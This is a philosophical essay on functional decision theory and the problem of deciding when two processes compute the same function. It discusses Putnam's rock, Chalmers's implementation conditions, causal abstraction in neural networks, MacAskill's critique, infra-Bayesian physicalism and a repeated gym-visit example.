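A variant called pragmatic FDT, which a decision theorist proposed in July 2026, goes further and drops the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same. It asks only whether there is an invertible translation $\phi$ between the inputs of two processes, and between their outputs, that turns one process into the other. If $f$ is the agent's decision function and $g$ is a process elsewhere in the world, they are isomorphic when

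$$g = \phi \circ f \circ \phi^{-1}$$

Read from right to left, the formula translates an input of $g$ into an input of $f$, applies $f$, and translates the result into an output of $g$. For the calculators, $\phi$ leaves the keystrokes unchanged and flips the sign of every answer, so the calculators are isomorphic whatever the foreign sign means. The translation can also treat many physical states as one, so every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as the same input. One calculator can even have a key that the other lacks, as long as the two correspond in the cases the agent cares about.

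The agent then decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her default.
2. She looks for translations $\phi$ that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world. She can inspect code, test both processes on varied inputs, or check a predictor's record with randomised trials.
3. For each $\phi$, she finds the policy $f$ with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that choosing $f$ also sets the other process to $\phi \circ f \circ \phi^{-1}$. She weights this by her probability $p$ that $\phi$ holds. With probability $1-p$, the world behaves as CDT assumed.
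4. If the best of these policies beats the default, she adopts it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

Suppose she is playing a twin prisoner's dilemma, and by default she expects the other player to defect. Defecting is then worth $1,000. If she assigns probability $p$ to the other player being a copy, cooperating is worth 1,000,000$p$ dollars, so she should cooperate if $p$ is above one in a thousand.

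Taken literally, though, the last step has a flaw. Suppose the agent is certain that she faces a copy, but her default calculation leaves out the connection between them and assigns probability 1 to the copy cooperating. She might expect this because she knows her copy follows pragmatic FDT. Defecting is then worth $1,001,000 under CDT. Cooperating is worth only $1,000,000, which doesn't beat the default, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. This happens whenever her default probability that the copy will cooperate is above 99.9%. The obvious repair is to assume $\phi$ when valuing the default act too, which makes defecting against a known copy worth $1,000.

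Pragmatic FDT handles the calculators well, and it makes progress on MacAskill's version of Newcomb's problem. A commenter on his critique imagines a simulation that outputs "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box". The agent only needs to know that taking one box while the simulation outputs "une boîte" is better than taking two while it outputs "deux boîtes". But to decide what to do, an agent needs to know which translation makes her isomorphic to another process, not just that they are isomorphic.

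### The twin who does the opposite

Consider a twin who runs the agent's program on the agent's inputs, but whose wiring is crossed at the last step. When the program returns "cooperate", the twin defects, and when it returns "defect", the twin cooperates. The twin is isomorphic to the agent, just as an ordinary copy is, but the payoffs are very different:

| | Twin who does the same | Twin who does the opposite |
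|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

She should cooperate with the ordinary copy and defect against the crossed one. If she knows the crossed copy is isomorphic to her and assumes their outputs correspond in the obvious way, she cooperates and gets nothing. This mistake costs her $1,001,000, about a thousand times what she would lose by mistaking a stranger for a copy.

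CDT also recommends defecting against the crossed twin, so an agent loses nothing here if it misses the connection, but it can do worse if it notices the connection and gets the translation wrong.

The agent also cannot treat the existence of a translation as evidence of a connection. In a single game, each player has two possible outputs, which can be paired in two ways, and one of those pairings always makes the players' actual choices match. For example, an agent who defects against a program that always cooperates matches it if we pair her "defect" with its "cooperate". If two processes counted as the same whenever some relabelling made their outputs agree, every two-output process would count as the same as every other.

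Looking at more games helps, but how much depends on what we may relabel. A program that returns "cooperate" or "defect" in each of ten games has one of 1,024 possible tables. If we may relabel only the outputs, each table is equivalent only to itself and its opposite. If we may also relabel the games however we like, a table that cooperates in three games is equivalent to all 240 tables that cooperate in three or seven, almost a quarter of the total. A useful version of the criterion therefore needs an independent reason for choosing its translation.

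For the crossed twin, the reason is its wiring. An engineer could trace the wires, or run both players on many varied problems and see that their choices always differ. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends a general view of this kind, in which a system implements a computation if its mechanisms make systematic differences to its later states when we intervene on it. On this view, we may have to choose which voltages to treat as inputs and outputs, but after that the device determines what happens.

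Once we know what the device does, changing its labels makes no difference to FDT's advice. Let $R(a)$ be what the twin does if the agent's function returns $a$, and let $U(a, b)$ be the agent's payoff when she does $a$ and the twin does $b$. She should choose the $a$ that maximises $U(a, R(a))$. Now rename the twin's acts using any invertible translation $\sigma$. The twin's response becomes $R'(a) = \sigma(R(a))$, and the payoffs, written in the new names, become $U'(a, b) = U(a, \sigma^{-1}(b))$. So

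$$U'(a, R'(a)) = U\big(a, \sigma^{-1}(\sigma(R(a)))\big) = U(a, R(a))$$

MacAskill gets different advice from different interpretations because he makes the arrow's existence depend on the interpretation. If we instead keep the arrow and translate what it points to, every act has the same value as before, so the advice stays the same.

### What remains of the objection

This answer to MacAskill assumes that we know $R$, which includes what the twin would do if the agent's function returned something that it doesn't in fact return. Nobody can observe this directly, and the engineer's tests vary only the players' inputs. For the crossed twin, we can safely extrapolate from these tests because the wires carry every output in the same way, whatever problem produced it. Extrapolating is much less safe for two people, since we can't trace anything like a crossed wire between one person's reasoning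 and the other's.

Functional indeterminacy is also harder to handle than the minus sign, because regrouping the gate's voltages isn't a relabelling. OR returns the same answer for three of its four input pairs, while "exclusive or" divides them two and two, and no invertible translation turns one pattern into the other. In a decision problem, we can use the payoffs to group the outputs, since the agent can treat two of her twin's acts as the same if they are worth the same to her. But payoffs don't determine which inputs to group together, so they don't settle when two agents face the same problem.

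Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who replied to MacAskill, concedes that the lack of an account of these suppositions is a big challenge. He suggests that an agent could treat them as subjective, as many Bayesians treat the probabilities in a decision problem, though he admits that less indeterminacy would be better. He also says that he needs facts about which computations a physical system performs anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on them. This gives him a reason to hope that such facts exist, but it isn't evidence that they do. His suggestion about subjectivity seems more promising to me, because an agent can be unsure whether her twin's wires are crossed and still act sensibly. If the twin must be either an ordinary copy or a crossed one, with probability $c$ of being crossed, cooperating is worth $1,000,000(1-c)$ dollars and defecting is worth $1,000(1-c)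 + 1,001,000c$, so she should cooperate if $c$ is below 49.95%.

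## A rock, a wall and an economy read as computers

For the crossed twin, the wiring shows which translation is right. Without such a constraint, translations are easy to find. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam wanted to refute the view that having a mind is running the right program, but his argument also threatens FDT. If a rock computes an agent's decision function, then supposing that her function returned something else means supposing that the rock was different too.

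### The rock and the wall

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument for a machine that alternates between two states. The argument works equally well for a machine that cycles through three, which we can call "waiting", "weighing" and "cooperating".

Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. The states it passes through in the seven minutes therefore form seven groups with no overlap, $s_1$ to $s_7$, and we can label them as follows:

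| Minute starting | Rock's state | Machine's state |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | Waiting |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | Weighing |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | Cooperating |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | Waiting |
| 12:04 | $s_5$ | Weighing |
| 12:05 | $s_6$ | Cooperating |
| 12:06 | $s_7$ | Waiting |

"Waiting" means being in $s_1$, $s_4$ or $s_7$, "weighing" means being in $s_2$ or $s_5$, and "cooperating" means being in $s_3$ or $s_6$. Whenever the rock was in a state labelled "waiting", it went on to one labelled "weighing", and so on, as the machine's rule requires. If that is all it takes to run the machine, the rock ran it. But if we write "defecting" instead of "cooperating", then in the same seven minutes the rock also ran a machine that defects. The labels always fit because we first work out what the machine does and then attach the results to whatever states the rock went through.

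*Computation in Context* (2024) calls the underlying theory the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system implements a machine if we can map the system's states onto the machine's so that the transitions match. The theory is attractive because it covers many kinds of computing machine with one familiar idea, but most philosophers think it can't be right as it stands.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in much less detail. He claimed that his wall implements Wordstar, a word-processing program, under the right interpretation, and that computation is therefore relative to an observer and not intrinsic to physics. MacAskill's view of the two calculators is close to Searle's.

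### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that "whenever" has to cover more than the seven minutes that occurred. A system implements a machine only if it *would* make the right transition however it came to be in the relevant state. The rock fails this test. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have gone from its "waiting" state to a state with no label. The rock also has nothing corresponding to any states the machine never reached during those minutes.

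He then shows that Putnam could easily repair the argument by assuming that the object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of distinct states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever one sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Suppose we add a fourth state to our machine, "defecting", which leads to "waiting" but which no other state leads to. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive readings "waiting", "weighing", "cooperating" and so on. With the dial at 2, we label the first reading "defecting", the second "waiting", and continue from there. The dial was in fact at 1, but if somebody had set it to 2, the object would have moved from "defecting" to "waiting", as the rule requires. The same method works for any finite automaton without inputs.

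Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to matter. Each goes through a fixed sequence of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if she had seen something different. A decision function also takes inputs, so an object that computes one must respond to them. A rock with a clock and a dial does not, because it goes through the same states whichever game we describe to it.

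Putnam made a weaker claim about machines with inputs, that any such machine implements every automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a memory that records all its inputs, it implements the second, which Chalmers finds very counterintuitive. Each possible record is a distinct physical state, so we can label it with whatever state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs.

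The result is a problem for anyone who thinks agents must share a procedure as well as a mathematical function. It need not be a problem for a defender of FDT who thinks a decision function is just a mathematical function, because then the insides of the two machines don't matter, and the outputs of rocks and walls don't depend on their inputs in the right way.

To capture procedures, Chalmers uses machines whose states have parts. The rule specifies how the next value of each part depends on the current values of the others, and an implementation must assign each part to its own region of the physical system. The recording trick then fails, because the rule will almost certainly make the next value of one part depend on the other parts. If three parts each keep their own record of the inputs, what the first records next is the same whatever the other two contain. Each part could instead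 copy the records of all three, but the records would then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could meet these requirements this way.

He admits that his account still allows these enormous systems as a logical possibility, and that it needs a further condition to exclude them, perhaps that one uniform mechanism must underlie each transition. The requirement of separate regions also seems too strict, because a computer with virtual memory is still running its program when a value moves between physical locations.

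Many authors besides Chalmers have added conditions. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen who have defended the computational theory of mind against the charge that implementation is trivial, and notes that they generally concede that an unrestricted mapping is fatal to the theory and then restrict the mapping. For example, Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* proposes a condition on when two physical states implement the same computational state. We assumed that $s_1$ and $s_4$ do when we labelled both "waiting".

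Others doubt that transitions which never happened can matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, drops Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton, and defends the weaker claim that every such system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite time. A trace is the sequence of states the machine actually goes through. This is a serious challenge if the topic is consciousness, since it's odd to think that what a person feels now depends on things her brain isn't doing. It has much less force against FDT, because FDT depends on what would be different if a function had returned something else, and a trace contains only what the function did return.

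Even under all of Chalmers's conditions, one system can run several programs. He regards this as harmless, since ordinary computers do it all the time. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories like Chalmers's still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. For FDT, this means that proving an opponent runs the agent's function doesn't establish that the function produces the opponent's choice. A laptop might run a perfect copy of the agent in one window and send in a move chosen by a different program in another.

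### Neural networks and unrestricted maps

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face Putnam's problem in practice when they try to work out which algorithm a trained network is running. One popular method is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that intervening on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. This is close to what Chalmers asked for, since it tests what would have happened if the system's internal states had been different.

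To run the test, one first chooses an alignment map $\phi$, which re-expresses the activity in one layer of the network as a list of new coordinates, and sets aside some of these to stand for a variable $v$ in the algorithm. One then feeds the network an input $x$, replaces the coordinates for $v$ with the values they take on another input $x'$, translates back into ordinary activity, and lets the network finish. Write $z_v$ for the coordinates that stand for $v$, $z_r$ for the rest, and $N$ for what the remaining layers do. The network passes if

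$$N\big(\phi^{-1}(z_v(x'),\, z_r(x))\big) = f\big(x,\; v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

The right-hand side is the algorithm's output on $x$ when we set $v$ to the value it has on $x'$. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the equation holds.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything that is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

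- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The assumptions make it fairly clear why the theorem is true. Since a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. Since every output has some pattern of activity that produces it, the map can then translate the algorithm's result back into a pattern that gives the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. We did the same thing with the rock, where the labels did all the computing.

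Their experiments show that one can find such maps by ordinary training, at least in some cases. In the first task, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to say whether the statement "the first two lists are equal" had the same truth value as "the last two lists are equal". A small three-layer network learned to do this almost perfectly. The researchers then tested three algorithms against it, using maps of increasing power:

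- One algorithm works out both equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer.
- Another works out only the left-hand equality as a separate step, and showed the same pattern.
- The last simply copies the first list and then computes the answer in one go. It stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think that their non-linear map was too small to learn this one, because the network's activity does seem to contain the information.

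The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on the algorithm that computes both equalities, even for an untrained network with random weights.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model is given a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends as Kristi gives something to someone. It should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training. In the largest model, which began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, a powerful map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training.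 The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

These random networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and their scores come from a map that had learned the answers. An extra test supports this reading, because accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map. The maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so how well a map generalises depends on the kind of new case.

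It also explains how the networks can pass a test so similar to Chalmers's. He had already warned that his conditions become trivial to satisfy if the parts of the machine don't have to occupy separate regions, because one can then define a "part" as any convenient set of states of the whole. An unrestricted $\phi$ can define variables this way from the states of a whole layer of neurons. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would prevent this, but there is good evidence that networks spread information over many neurons, so the requirement would miss algorithms that a network really runs. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose between these options. They are inclined to trust the linear maps, since those track what the model can do, but they say they can't justify this formally.

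Suppose an agent wants to know whether a neural network that predicts her choices follows her procedure or only matches her answers. If she allows any mapping from the network's states to a procedure's states, she will always conclude that the network follows her procedure, and she would also conclude that it follows a rival procedure she has never used.

### The economy

MacAskill applies the worry about mappings to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose some physical process in the US economy happens to be isomorphic to an agent's algorithm. When she imagines the algorithm returning a different answer, she must also imagine a different economy. This would probably change how good the imagined outcome is, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

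In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mapping in question matches "cooperate" to a recession and "defect" to steady growth, and that a recession would cost the agent $2,000,000. If she counts the economy as computing her function, she values cooperating with her exact copy at $1,000,000 minus $2,000,000, a loss of $1,000,000, and defecting at $1,000. So she defects and gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 from cooperating, to avoid a recession that her choice doesn't affect. FDT needs some restriction on mappings that excludes this economy.

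It is better to judge a mapping by how much work the translation takes than by how simple its rule is. The foreign calculator's rule, "flip the sign", is short and covers every sum, but so is the rock's, which is "run the machine for $t$ steps and attach the result to whatever the rock is doing in minute $t$". Following the rock's rule means running the whole machine, so the rock contributes nothing. An encrypted copy of the agent still counts, provided that decrypting it takes much less work than reasoning as she does. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a reply on LessWrong, similarly holds that the arguments in its title fail as a matter of computational complexity.

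The test is less helpful when the function is easy to compute. Working out whether to cooperate with a known copy takes a few additions, so a translation could do all of that work and still seem simple. Chalmers also objects that no objective line seems to separate natural states from unnatural ones. He needs an objective line because he thinks that whether something has a mind is an objective matter. An agent choosing between two acts can use a vague line, as long as she can assign probabilities to the cases near it.

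Chalmers himself proposes a different restriction, that the mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. Some feature of the economy would have to represent the game's description, and the economy's output would have to correspond to the agent's answer in every game she might face. Under a fixed mapping, the chance of matching by luck is tiny, as it was for Carol's coins. So almost certainly no such economy exists, and MacAskill's example is much more far-fetched than it sounds.

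But a wildly improbable match is still possible, and the counterfactual test gives no reason why it shouldn't count. Carol's table passes the test, because it would have returned the maximiser's answer for any other description it received. The test also fails to distinguish MacAskill's economy from one that matches for a reason. Suppose that prices depend on millions of traders who weigh the same considerations as the agent and reason as she does. Then if we suppose that her function returned something else, we should also suppose that prices were different, and an FDT agent who ignored this would be mistaken.

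The remaining restriction is that the agent must be able to use the mapping. The pragmatic version of FDT includes something like this, because its agent acts only on translations that she considers probable. An agent with no information about a hidden match between herself and the economy has no idea which way round it would go. Let $q$ be her probability that the economy matches her with "cooperate" corresponding to a recession, and $q'$ her probability that it matches her with "defect" corresponding to one. If a recession would cost her $L$, the possible match makes cooperating worse than defecting by

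$$qL - q'L = (q - q')L$$

This is zero if she considers the two equally likely, so she can ignore the economy however much she cares about it. The same goes for the rock. She could find a mapping on which the rock cooperates and another on which it defects, and she learns nothing about her own choice from either.

This doesn't help if an honest informant tells the agent that the economy matches her by accident, and which of its states goes with which of her choices. She can use that information, and an EDT agent would. An FDT agent should ignore it, just as she should ignore the news that Carol's table is correct. For her, "use" has to mean something stronger, that she can establish the match without first working out her own answer. The traders who reason as she does pass this test, and so does the encrypted copy once she knows how to decrypt it. The rock, the wall and MacAskill's economy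 all fail, because the only way to set up the mapping is to find out what she does and then compare. This standard is as imprecise here as it was for programs.

### Finding computations in a physical world

So far we have started with two systems and asked whether they match. An agent who knows only how the physical world behaves has a harder task, because she has to find out which computations the world contains and which of them are instances of herself. Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* approaches a related question in ethics, using Bayesian inference to attribute preferences to structures in a cellular automaton, a simulated world of cells that change according to fixed rules. The most developed attempt at the problem in decision theory is *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

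In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. It covers the state of the physical world and the computational universe, which lists what every program outputs. An operation called the bridge transform uses this belief to work out which facts about programs the physical world makes manifest, which roughly means which programs the world runs.

Suppose the physical world consists of one lamp, and there is one program, which returns 0 or 1. The agent doesn't know what the program returns, but believes the lamp is on if it returns 1 and off if it returns 0. Then the program's output can't change without the lamp changing too, so this world runs the program. If she believes instead that the lamp is on whatever the program returns, the output can change while the lamp stays the same, so nothing requires the world to be running the program.

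The agent's uncertainty about the program has to be Knightian, meaning that she has a set of probability distributions, doesn't weigh them against each other, and prepares for the worst. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform breaks down, and more or less every program counts as always running. The theory would then always imply that the universe is running 2 + 2. Putnam reached a very similar conclusion by a quite different argument.

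To find herself, the agent looks for where the world runs her source code, and on which inputs. Each input is a history of past actions and observations, so she also learns from them what her instances have seen. When she considers a policy, she supposes that her program follows it only on real histories, meaning those where the world has actually run her program at every earlier stage. She takes no responsibility for copies created with fake memories. Updateless decision theory would make her responsible for them, and Kosoy and Appel object that an agent who can't trust her memory can't learn. They call their definition of a real history tentative.

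The theory deals with the rock reasonably well. Under the bridge transform, the rock runs the agent's program only if she believes a hypothesis on which the rock's state depends on what her program returns. Kosoy and Appel want agents to favour simple hypotheses, and physics predicts the rock's behaviour without mentioning her program. But the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If she started out convinced that the economy depended on her program, she would conclude that the economy was running it. The transform gives the precise consequences of her beliefs about dependence, but it doesn't determine which of those beliefs she should hold. It still improves on FDT's graph in one way, because she can have many hypotheses about dependence and learn which fit her observations.

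The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Her preferences must concern which programs the world runs and what they output, and running more programs can never be worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent who cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one. She must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and a world containing both experiences as the best. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, and for a selfish agent nothing is worse than death. Kosoy regards this conflict with ordinary human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. When a reader asked how the theory could describe people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that the short answer was "I don't know" and that every solution so far requires accepting something philosophically strange.

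## This week's gym visit and next week's

The nearest other instances of an agent's decision function may be in her own future. Yudkowsky and Soares describe somebody who values getting fit at $1,000,000 but hates exercise so much that skipping a scheduled gym day is worth $1,000 to her. Getting fit takes a few dozen trips to the gym. Their CDT agent, Carl, never goes, because he doesn't think going today will get his future selves to go. Their FDT agent, Fiona, notices that she will face much the same decision next week. "If there are no relevant differences" between the two decisions, she should assume that she will keep going if she goes today and keep skipping if she skips today. If getting fit takes 36 weekly visits, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $36,000 worth of skipped days, so she goes.

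Carl's failure depends on his having no deadline. Suppose he must fit his 36 visits into exactly 36 weeks. If he has gone 35 times, the last visit costs him $1,000 and brings him $1,000,000, so he goes. In the 35th week he can foresee this, so he goes then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Without a deadline, he can always start a week later, gaining $1,000 and losing nothing, and next week he will think the same. So the example works for goals that one can always put off.

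*UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, an Alignment Forum post about updateless decision theory, has a similar example. Somebody brushes his teeth late at night because his future selves will be in the same situation and decide for the same reasons, which makes it "basically one decision tiled across time". But no two nights are exactly alike, and neither are two gym days. The date will have changed by next week, and the weather, Fiona's mood and her opinion of exercise may have changed too.

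### When today is special

Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, finds the same structure in ordinary willpower. He starts from evidence that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically:

$$V = \frac{V_0}{1 + kD}$$

Here $V_0$ is what the reward would be worth immediately, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose each visit contributes an equal share of Fiona's fitness, worth about $27,800, which she enjoys 30 days later, and suppose $k$ is 1 per day. On a gym day, skipping is worth $1,000 and going is worth 27,800/31, or about $900, so she skips. A week earlier, skipping that visit was worth $125 and going was worth about $730, so she planned to go.

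Now suppose she thinks today's choice also settles next week's. Going both times is worth about $1,630 and skipping both times $1,125, so she goes. With these numbers, a link to a single later week is enough to change her mind. But Ainslie remarks that "the devil is in the word 'relevant.'" If she can find a reason why today shouldn't count, usually that "today is special", she can skip today and still expect to go next week.

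There is some evidence that people reason like this. In experiments that Ainslie cites, subjects made a series of choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later. They chose the larger reward more often when the experimenters pointed out that their current choice might predict their later ones, though making the first choice binding for the whole series had a larger effect. In another experiment, alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Believing they had drunk alcohol made them crave it, whether or not they actually had.

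These results fit an ordinary causal link between the weeks at least as well as they fit FDT. According to Ainslie, a lapse does damage because the person notices it and expects less of herself afterwards, and Carl could take that into account too. The link Fiona relies on should hold even if she forgets by next week what she did today, and the experiments don't test that.

FDT does suggest judging an excuse by supposing that one acts on it whenever it applies. If Fiona skips because she is tired, she should suppose that she skips every time she is tired. This delays her very little if she is tired one week in fifty. If she is tired nine weeks in ten, she will need about seven years to make her 36 visits.

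### A new node every week

The FDT formula, read literally, doesn't support even this much. Fiona intervenes on a variable whose label contains her observations $x$, which Yudkowsky and Soares define as her whole history of observations. That history gets longer every week, so two gym days would have different labels even if they felt exactly alike.

This matters in their treatment of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. Fiona's graph has one variable for her output when she sees the second box full and another for her output when she sees it empty. To decide what to do about a full box, she sets the first variable and leaves $q$, her probability of taking both boxes if she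 sees an empty one, unchanged.

If we treat the gym the same way, Fiona has one variable for 5 March and another for 12 March. Setting the variable for 5 March doesn't change the probability that she goes on 12 March. If she doesn't already expect to go in later weeks, going on 5 March costs her $1,000 and achieves nothing, so she skips, as Carl does. To get the answer they want, Yudkowsky and Soares have to add an arrow between the two variables, and the formula can't supply that arrow.

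Moods cause a further problem if they change what Fiona wants. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer. Because an agent's utilities are part of $P$, they give the agent two possible decision functions, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't. By the same reasoning, a bad mood that makes Fiona hate exercise more gives her a different $P$ as well as a different $x$.

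Topper uses the whole structure of the problem as the function's input instead of the agent's observations. This removes the date from the input, but Fiona still has to decide whether being tired is part of the problem's structure.

### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that they mention only in footnotes. In it, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and then does whatever the policy assigns to what she observes. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, had already made a similar change to it. His original version chose the best act for whatever input the agent received. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, he explains that he had assumed this would also produce the best overall policy, because the theory accounted for connections between different instances of itself.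 He then found an apparent counterexample.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised version as

$$f^* = \underset{f}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

where $f$ is a policy, $E$ is a way that things might turn out, and $M(f, E)$ is how probable the agent thinks $E$ is if she follows $f$. On observing $x$, she does $f^*(x)$. She can work out $f^*$ before she observes anything.

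This helps Fiona because she no longer has to show that 5 March and 12 March are the same input. We can think of each week's Fiona as a player in a game where all the players want the same thing. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* points out that such players can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If all the others skip, one visit costs $1,000 and achieves nothing, so nobody has a reason to go. Choosing a policy means choosing for all the players together, and "go every week" is worth far more than "skip every week".

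But if Fiona's policy can depend on the date and she has no deadline, there is no best policy, because each week she delays starting is worth another $1,000. If her policy must treat every week the same, she has to choose between always going and always skipping, and always going is clearly better. So she still has to decide which differences between weeks her policy can depend on.

This decision also affects how hard the problem is. Suppose Fiona observes only whether she is tired each week. Over 36 weeks, a policy must assign an act to each of about 137 billion possible histories, so the number of possible policies has about 41 billion digits. If her policy responds only to whether she is tired this week, there are four possible policies.

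Policy choice also assumes that the Fionas of different weeks start from the same beliefs. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, defines the best policy as the one that is best "as estimated by its prior beliefs", meaning the agent's beliefs before her observations. Later observations affect only which of the policy's instructions she follows. Suppose Fiona reads on 8 March that exercise is less effective than she thought. A policy she chose earlier can include an instruction for this only if she foresaw it. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, separates plannable observations, for which one could have prepared a response, from unplanned ones, for which one couldn't or didn't. Rain on a gym day is plannable, while a new argument about whether fitness is worth having probably isn't. If the argument leads Fiona to recalculate her policy from revised beliefs, she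 is strictly computing a different function on 12 March.

Small revisions often don't change what she does. Let $p$ be her probability that 36 visits will make her fit. Always going is worth $1,000,000p$ dollars and always skipping $36,000, so she should go if $p$ is above 3.6%. If $p$ falls from 60% to 40% during the week, she makes the same comparison with a different number and gets the same answer. But we have to ignore the change in $p$ to call the two comparisons one decision.

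*Coherent Care* attributes to Daniel Herrmann the view that theories of policies and theories of acts answer different questions. It finds a similar view in MacAskill's critique of FDT, and argues against this view. If the view is right, "go every week" can be Fiona's best policy while skipping is her best act today, so knowing the best policy would not help her decide whether to go today.

### Three levels of abstraction

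A level of abstraction is a rule that merges some inputs and some outputs, so that we treat them as the same. Let $\alpha$ be the rule for inputs and $\beta$ the rule for outputs. Two processes $f$ and $g$ are the same at that level if

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(g(y)) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \alpha(x) = \alpha(y)$$

and the rule merges at least one input of $f$ with an input of $g$. Without this last condition, two processes with nothing in common would count as the same, because there would be no merged inputs on which they could disagree. Merging differs from the translation between the two calculators, which was reversible, because it discards information.

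The table applies three levels to Fiona on two gym days and to a stranger at the dentist. Each cell gives the merged input, then the merged output.

| What happened | Fine: keep every detail | Useful: gym days, go or skip | Coarse: unpleasant duties, do or shirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona, tired on 5 March, rows for 40 minutes | 5 March, tired → rows | Gym day → goes | Duty → does it |
| Fiona, cheerful on 12 March, lifts weights | 12 March, cheerful → lifts weights | Gym day → goes | Duty → does it |
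| A stranger, nervous on 12 March, has a tooth filled | 12 March, nervous → has filling | Not a gym day | Duty → does it |

If we keep every detail, no two rows have the same input, so even Fiona's two weeks don't match. At the useful level her two weeks match, and the stranger isn't in the comparison. If we keep only duties, all three rows match, although the stranger's appointment has nothing to do with Fiona.

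Using the coarse level also leads Fiona to make bad decisions about her own life. Suppose she has flu, so a gym visit would cost her $20,000, and she could easily make it up the week after. A gym day with flu still counts as a day with an unpleasant duty, so she supposes that if she stays at home she will shirk every other duty too, and she goes to the gym.

The definition also applies to one process at two different times. Suppose Fiona skipped on 26 February and went on 5 March. At the useful level, her function returned both "skip" and "go" for a gym day, so it doesn't agree with itself. She needs a finer level that separates the two days, perhaps by whether she had resolved to get fit yet. Somebody who has always skipped therefore needs a relevant difference between today and the past to start going, just as somebody who always goes needs one to skip a day without giving up the habit.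 Ainslie describes addicts who have used up every such difference they can think of, though an epiphany sometimes gives them a new one.

### Choosing the level

Fiona could choose a level by keeping only what affects the payoffs, which means ignoring the date but not the flu. Applied strictly, this rule would still separate a week when skipping is worth $1,000 from one when it is worth $1,200, so she needs to tolerate some difference in payoffs. She could merge all the weeks in which skipping is worth less than $27,000, because always going is better than always skipping at any such value.

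We can use payoffs to decide which inputs to merge, but not to decide whether two processes that receive those inputs are alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a silly decision theory that always picks the alphabetically first act. Somebody who followed it would go to the gym every week, because "go" comes before "skip". He faces Fiona's payoffs and does what she does, so he matches her at the useful level. But if the options were called "attend" and "abstain", he would stay at home and Fiona would still go.

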